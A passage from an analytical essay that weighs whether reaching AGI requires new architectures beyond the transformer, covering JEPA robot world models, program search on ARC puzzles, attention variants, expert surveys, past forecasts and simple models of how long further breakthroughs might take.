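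Scale helped considerably. On the real arm, only models with at least 2 billion weights reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping something. Prediction error fell along a smooth curve as computation increased, but the curve suggested that the models were close to the best they could do with their current data and training. Changing the training helped. At first, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle in a simulated kitchen. After the researchers trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, working from their own predictions, and used sharper images, performance on the task rose steadily with computation.

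The largest training run used about 9.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 language model, released in 2024, took about 400 times as many. JEPA's poorer results may therefore reflect its smaller scale, and nobody yet knows whether it would keep improving at the scale of a leading language model.

### What AMI Labs has published

French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) follows AMI's output and lists several papers from October, including work on robot control, driving and financial data. It treats RoboJEPA as a test of AMI's ideas, but that paper comes mainly from Meta. Mahmoud Assran, one of RoboJEPA's senior authors, joined AMI in October.

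*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) comes from AMI, which all five of its authors list as an affiliation. It extends *LeWorldModel* (2026), a single-level JEPA, by stacking further levels on top. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below it. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes a target for the next level down. The lowest level chooses the actual movements.

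In one simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. Its leg positions changed quickly and were hard to predict far ahead, so the upper levels largely dropped them and kept the robot's location. The robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels took less computation.

In one control, all the levels shared one representation, and the robot did only a little over half as well. In another, the three-level model judged its plans by the most abstract representation but did not break the journey into stages, and it succeeded 22% of the time. The model needed both the abstract representation and the stages. Because the data and training were the same, this is good evidence that the architecture made the difference.

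The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, a third level made the results much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it. This indicates that long-range planning is still partly a problem of data, although French Tech Journal suggests that H-JEPA, if its results hold up, makes it a problem of architecture instead.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained one model to predict the next state and to propose actions. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, this raised planning success from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%, and on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. The model was competitive with established methods at imitating recorded behaviour. As with H-JEPA, the large gains are over earlier JEPAs, so they show that the approach is improving but not that it has overtaken others.

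### Whether JEPA replaces the transformer

Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a choice of what to predict. RoboJEPA's predictor is a transformer. H-JEPA's levels are a real change of architecture, but its image encoder and predictors are also transformers. In 2025 LeCun and two colleagues added a JEPA objective to the training of ordinary language models, which improved the models' results on several tasks. LeCun could therefore be right that predicting words is not enough even if the transformer survives.

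The argument against generative models is also weaker for text. Litman explains that LeCun regards language as already compressed, so the worry about wasting capacity on irrelevant pixels doesn't apply in the same way to words. The case for JEPA over language models therefore rests on the view that general intelligence needs to understand the physical world in a way that text cannot supply. The robot trials are relevant to that view, but they did not test mathematics or programming, which language models do well.

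World models that do generate images are also advancing. In September 2026 World Labs introduced Atlas, which is unrelated to the memory design of the same name. It is a transformer that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates up to a minute of video. World Labs says the model keeps improving with more computation. A fair trial of the two approaches would train a JEPA and a generative model on the same recordings with the same budget, then have both control the same robot.

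### Searching for a program

Supporters of symbolic designs want to fix the unreliability of neural networks. A network that has learned to add may still get a long sum wrong, but a program for addition works for numbers of any length. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone was not enough to beat their test and needed to be combined with a search for programs.

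For an ARC puzzle, such a search might start from a library of operations like "mirror the grid" or "recolour the largest object". The system strings operations together into programs, runs each one on the examples, then applies a program that solves them to the new grid. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since 64 operations give about a billion five-step programs. If a neural network can narrow each step to four likely operations, only 1,024 programs remain.

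SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, has a language model write programs and revise the promising ones. It then trains the model on the record of these searches so that the model makes better suggestions next time. ARC Prize credits SOAR with scoring up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a human-written library of operations.

AlexNot (2026), by Case and Danger, tests how far a search can get without a neural network. The search looks for the program that compresses the examples best, meaning the one with the shortest combined length of program and list of mistakes. Suppose a puzzle has three examples, each with an answer grid of 100 cells in ten colours. Listing every cell would take about 1,000 bits. A program of one operation, chosen from 64, takes six bits, and correcting two wrong cells takes about 23 more, for a total of 29. A program of three operations that makes no mistakes takes only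 18, so the search would prefer it. This rule favours short programs but accepts a longer one when it removes enough errors.

AlexNot finds candidate solutions by evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors based on the core knowledge that ARC puzzles assume. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%) at $0.000035 per puzzle. Running it on all 240 hidden competition puzzles would cost less than a cent. A related program, AlexNot-ODE, rediscovered known equations in physics, biology and business from small amounts of noisy data.

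Case and Danger combined AlexNot, a symbolic system, with NVIDIA's winning neural system from 2025. The combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, compared with the neural system's winning score of 24.03%. AlexNot therefore seems to have solved puzzles that the neural system missed, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

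The leading entries of 2026 scored far higher, and at least one, Frieder's, also searched for programs, using a language model to guide the search. An agent that writes a mathematical proof for Lean to check works similarly. The symbolic part of these systems is in the software around the model, so it is a harness rather than a new kind of network.

### Marcus on Astra's symbolic rules

In December 2025, Marcus was still arguing that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). On 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's ARC results, he called the model impressive (Marcus, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly created and used them.

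ARC Prize gives examples from Astra's notes. In one game Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving mechanisms of two colours in a fixed order. In another it recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. When Astra could run code, it wrote a small program to solve a maze, others for combat and for moving guards, and a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. The foundation had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

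Astra's harness supplied no rules or notation, so the symbols came from the model. However, Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to the harness.

Marcus called the post very tentative. He wrote that the key question is how robust the new ability is, predicted trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and regretted that OpenAI had told outsiders so little about how Astra works.

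Marcus also claimed vindication in an earlier essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, which argues that neural networks and symbol manipulation have complementary strengths and that neither is sufficient alone. The systems it discusses could run code, so they contained a conventional symbolic component. Astra's notes are a more interesting case because Astra wrote them without such a component.

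They support Marcus's view that reasoning well about a new situation requires explicit symbols and rules. But Marcus has also argued since 2001 that popular neural network designs are wrong for this, and Astra is evidence against that if it is an ordinary transformer. If a network can learn to use symbols through training, no architectural leap is needed to provide that ability. If OpenAI instead built in special machinery for symbols, Marcus was also right about the architecture, but the leap has already happened.

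Astra might also choose its moves without relying on its written notes and produce the notation alongside, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it had added differently. Researchers could test this by changing one rule in the notes, for example so that a button moves a block left instead of right. If Astra then plans as though the false rule were true until the screen shows otherwise, the symbols are part of how it reasons. Repeating the test in games with more rules and longer plans would begin to answer Marcus's question about robustness.

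### Changes already inside deployed models

The transformer has changed a lot since 2017, at least in models whose developers publish their designs. The most widespread change is the mixture of experts. An ordinary transformer uses all the weights in every layer for each token. A mixture of experts splits part of each layer into many smaller networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it can store much more than an ordinary transformer that needs the same amount of computation.

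Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that the experts aren't really diverse, because they all have the same structure. Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and proposes joining it to differently built modules for vision, hearing, control and working memory. The experts do have the same structure, but that doesn't show that a machine needs the brain's variety of structures, since identical networks can learn different functions from different data.

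Other changes reduce the computation attention requires. With sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small, fast component scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, at most 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek reported about the same quality as before at a much lower cost for long texts.

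Linear attention goes further and replaces the growing record of past tokens with a table S of fixed size:

S_new = S_old + v × kᵀ

The model adds each token's value v to the table under its key k, and later looks it up with a query. The computation per token no longer grows with the length of the text, but a fixed table cannot hold every detail of a long document, so developers often build hybrids, with one layer of full attention for every three layers that use a table. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a hybrid called Kimi Linear and a model with full attention on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored somewhat higher and needed up to 75% less memory for its record of the text. That same month MiniMax, another Chinese company, went back to full attention because it had found weaknesses in its hybrid's multi-step reasoning.

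These changes have mostly made models cheaper. They are not leaps, because a larger or slower transformer could have gained the same abilities, but the lower costs let developers use more weights and longer texts.

One variant of linear attention comes closer to being a leap. A design called DeltaNet also erases old entries as it writes new ones, which multiplies the table by

I − β × k × kᵀ

where I leaves the table unchanged and β sets how much to erase. The original design limits β to between 0 and 1. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that raising the limit to 2 allows the model to track changes that it otherwise could not. With β = 2 and a key that points from one entry to another, the formula exchanges the two entries exactly. With β = 1 it replaces both with their average, and the original values are lost.

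A single layer of this kind can therefore follow the five-object puzzle through any number of swaps in one pass, if its arithmetic is exact. If the usual assumptions about TC⁰ hold, no ordinary transformer can do this in one pass, whatever its training data. But an ordinary transformer can solve the same puzzle by writing out its steps, so even this change does more to speed up the model than to expand the kinds of problems it can solve.

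## Expert judgement and forecasts based on the number of leaps

Nobody has published a fair comparison of a new design with the largest transformers, so the case for further leaps still rests partly on what researchers expect. Critics often cite a 2025 survey in which most respondents doubted that current methods would lead to AGI.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 as part of a report on AI research. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (AAAI, 2025).

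The survey had 475 participants. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people. With 200 respondents, sampling error would rarely exceed six percentage points, but people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

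The question also did not mention architecture. A researcher who expected a new training method to supply the missing abilities could have answered "unlikely" and still rejected the architecture claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides the debate into two questions: whether more computing power and data will keep bringing gains, and whether those gains will be enough for AGI. Doubt about either is a reason to answer "unlikely". Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the huge investments in scaling for a different reason. He called them misplaced because no comparable effort had gone into understanding the models (quoted in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute*).

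Another AAAI question was more directly about the architecture claim. Of those who answered it, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. It is unclear how they would have classified a language model that writes and runs its own programs.

The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and no language model had solved a famous open problem. The respondents may still hold the same opinion, but they gave it before most of the evidence from the ARC games and mathematics existed.

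### Newer surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

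The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The survey closed on 11 May, nine days before OpenAI announced its first major mathematical result of the year.

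Forecast dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, who gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable by 2116. A late date is also weak evidence about architecture, since a respondent might expect ordinary transformers to reach that level slowly.

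### Researchers who want a new design

LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that language models are basically a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, mainly because text leaves out so much about the physical world. Chollet called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, partly because he thought they drew researchers away from other ideas. He has narrowed his objection since o3's results.

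Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He expected current methods to improve somewhat further and then stall, and thought a system that learns like a person was five to 20 years away. He did not say that the missing idea had to be an architecture.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as possible, because scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

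Jerry Tworek is a more surprising critic because he helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he once believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, but now says it has not brought AI to AGI. He still considers it a necessary step.

In an interview that the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn summarizes, Tworek calls the transformer the bottleneck to faster progress (许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*). He thinks it has lasted so long partly because alternatives were hard to test. A researcher had to write difficult code, show that the idea worked at small scale, and then persuade a company to devote far more computing power to it. AI agents now make the code easier to write. His company, Core Automation, uses them to revisit abandoned designs and look for a model that learns from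 its users.

This plausibly explains how a better design could exist without anyone having found it. But it is also consistent with there being no better design, and Tworek's company has not yet shown that it has one.

### People who think current methods are enough

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a podcast interview in spring 2026 that the company had settled whether text-based models could reach AGI, and that they would. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, went further in March 2026, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang's claim was more modest than it sounded, because he also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

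A well-known theorem states that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. This seems to imply that different abilities need different designs, but Andrew Gordon Wilson, a professor at New York University, and three colleagues argued in 2023 that real problems are a special case because they contain simple regularities. They found that neural networks also favour simple patterns, even with random weights, and that a network designed for images could pick up regularities in unrelated kinds of data. This work makes a single general architecture more plausible, although it does not show that the transformer is that architecture.

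Many employees of the leading companies also expect rapid progress. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow that research. Automating AI research is a different milestone from AGI, and automated researchers might produce a new architecture.

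Nearly all of these people have a financial interest in being right. OpenAI needs investors to believe in its models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. LeCun, Sutskever and Tworek have raised money for alternatives, and Chollet co-founded Ndea, which combines neural networks with program search. Some presumably chose their companies because of their opinions, so a financial interest does not prove bias. But a founder's confidence is weak evidence until others can test the product.

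### How past predictions turned out

Forecasters of every kind underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives several examples, including Todd's own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports another example from a panel of 339 experts.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
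| LEAP experts, 2025: 60% chance that AI solves such a problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026: by the end of the year, AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the mathematical results. Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

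Critics have also made specific predictions about what language models could not learn. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not know that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models trained on text could answer such questions. Knoop and Chollet argued that deep learning alone would not beat the first ARC test. Two months later o3's result appeared to contradict them, although Chollet suspected that o3 was searching for solutions rather than relying on deep learning alone.

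Other sceptical predictions held up well. In December 2022, before GPT-4 was released, Marcus predicted that it would still invent facts and would not be AGI. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

Some optimists were badly wrong about dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site tracks the "loudest" predictions, so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Advances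 they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

None of this directly tests the architecture claim, because most of the predictions were about what AI would do and when. An exception is Sutskever's plan from early 2019, as Tworek recalls it, to train a huge generative model on all available data and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reasoning models followed that plan.

A forecast also needs a clear definition before anyone can grade it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report does not define AGI. Benaich judged two of the previous year's ten predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

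### How much progress came from architecture

The history of language models offers a different kind of evidence. If new architectures produced most of their past progress, it would be more reasonable to expect the next big advance to come from another new architecture.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given prediction accuracy halved every eight or nine months. It also estimated that the transformer cut this computation by a factor of between three and 46, equivalent to about one to four years of progress at that rate. This was more than 10% of the total gain from better algorithms. However, most of the recent improvement came from larger models and more data.

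*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives the transformer much more credit. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design with a running memory, with increasing amounts of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated a gap of about 77 times for the largest models of 2017. Other improvements, such as later changes to the transformer, seemed to give about the same advantage at every scale.

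They estimate that the switch to the transformer accounts for about 72% of the efficiency gains they could measure at the scale of 2023. They calculate this share using logarithms because efficiency gains multiply. For example, if all improvements together cut the computation needed by a factor of 1,000, and one of them cuts it by a factor of 100, that one accounts for two-thirds of the gain, since 100 is 10² and 1,000 is 10³.

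This is good evidence that an architecture can matter enormously, and it gives the critics a precedent. It also shows why small trials can mislead, since a design that barely beats the transformer with a billion weights might be far ahead or behind at a thousand times that scale.

But a gain in efficiency is different from a leap. These studies measure each improvement by the computation it saved, so they assume that the old design could have reached the same accuracy with more computation. They don't show whether an LSTM could ever have reached the abilities of today's models, although if it needed enough extra computation, the practical effect would be much the same as if it couldn't.

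Both studies also measure only how well a model predicts text. They leave out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which brought the first big gains on the ARC puzzles and involved no new architecture. The record therefore contains one very important change of architecture, followed by nine years in which the best-known advances came mostly from scale, training methods and harnesses.

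### How long two or three leaps might take

The calculation below illustrates how long the remaining major leaps might take if zelphirkalt is right that there are two or three. Its inputs are assumptions.

Leaps arrive independently, one every four years on average. On average, t/4 leaps then arrive in t years. Writing x for this number, the chance that at least three have arrived is

P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

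The terms in brackets cover the cases where none, one or two have arrived. After 10.7 years, x is 2.675 and the chance is 50%.

| Leaps needed | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 years | 2.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 2.1 years | 6.7 years | 15.6 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 10.7 years | 21.3 years |

If we count from December 2026, the median date is August 2033 for two leaps and August 2037 for three. Doubling the pace of leaps halves every figure in the table, so the medians become about 3.4 and 5.4 years. "Several leaps away" can therefore mean a few years or a few decades.

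The weakest assumption is how often leaps occur. Astral Codex Ten's list has three landmarks in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, or one every 3.3 years, and at that rate the median wait for three more would be 8.9 years. Only the transformer was a change of architecture, though, and at one leap every ten years the median wait for three is 27 years. Even that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. By a standard statistical test, one leap in ten years is compatible with averages from one every two years to one every few centuries.

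A leap also takes time to become useful. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, five years after the transformer. Any such delay after the last leap adds to the totals.

### When AI speeds up the research

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, do not count leaps. They estimate when AI will automate coding and then research. One milestone is an "automated coder", at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give their changing medians:

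| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April they moved their dates forward mainly because models could complete longer programming tasks than expected. One of their methods in August started from the speed-up that AI already gives programmers. Kokotajlo put this at 2 times and thought that an automated coder would need 20. If the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, the wait is

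5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast was earlier because it combined several methods.

Before these revisions, the group had published a scenario, *AI 2027*, that described what they saw as the most likely timing. When they published median dates later than the scenario's, several newspapers reported a delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* explains that the most likely date and the median are different things. If a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely single year but gives substantial weight to the decades after it, the median will be later than 2027, even though the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed.

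On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence could also arrive as soon as 2027.

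A speed-up of 1.7 times would shorten the median wait for three leaps from 10.7 years to 6.3. If the pace instead starts at one leap every four years and doubles every three years, the median wait is 5.4 years. But a general speed-up may not apply to rare conceptual advances. Tworek expects human researchers to matter for about two more years, yet says agents are still poor at open-ended exploration and at forming precise hypotheses.

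Other steps can also hold research back. Suppose that half the time behind each leap goes into coding and analysis and the other half into large training runs. If AI makes coding and analysis ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the training runs, a leap that would have taken four years takes 2.2, an overall speed-up of only 1.8 times. Experts disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

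### Parallel work and an uncertain number of leaps

The table treats research as a single stream of discoveries. Suppose instead that three separate teams each look for a different missing piece, such as lasting memory or a better world model, and that each takes four years on average. The chance that all three have succeeded after t years is

P = (1 − e^(−t/4))³

The median falls from 10.7 years to 6.3. This assumes that the additional teams bring more people and computing power. If the teams split the original resources and each takes 12 years on average, the median rises to 18.9 years. Parallel work is impossible if one leap depends on another.

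The number of leaps is also uncertain, and it might be zero. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance each to zero, one, two, three and five leaps, and assumes they arrive at the original pace. The chance that no more leaps are needed is then 20% today, 44% after five years and 50% after about 6.3 years. After 21 years, there is still a 10% chance that at least one more is needed. The median is close to the one for exactly two leaps, but the range of plausible dates is much wider.

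Outsiders may not know when to update such a forecast, because the companies do not publish their leading designs. If an unpublished model already contains one of three necessary leaps, the median wait is 6.7 years rather than 10.7.
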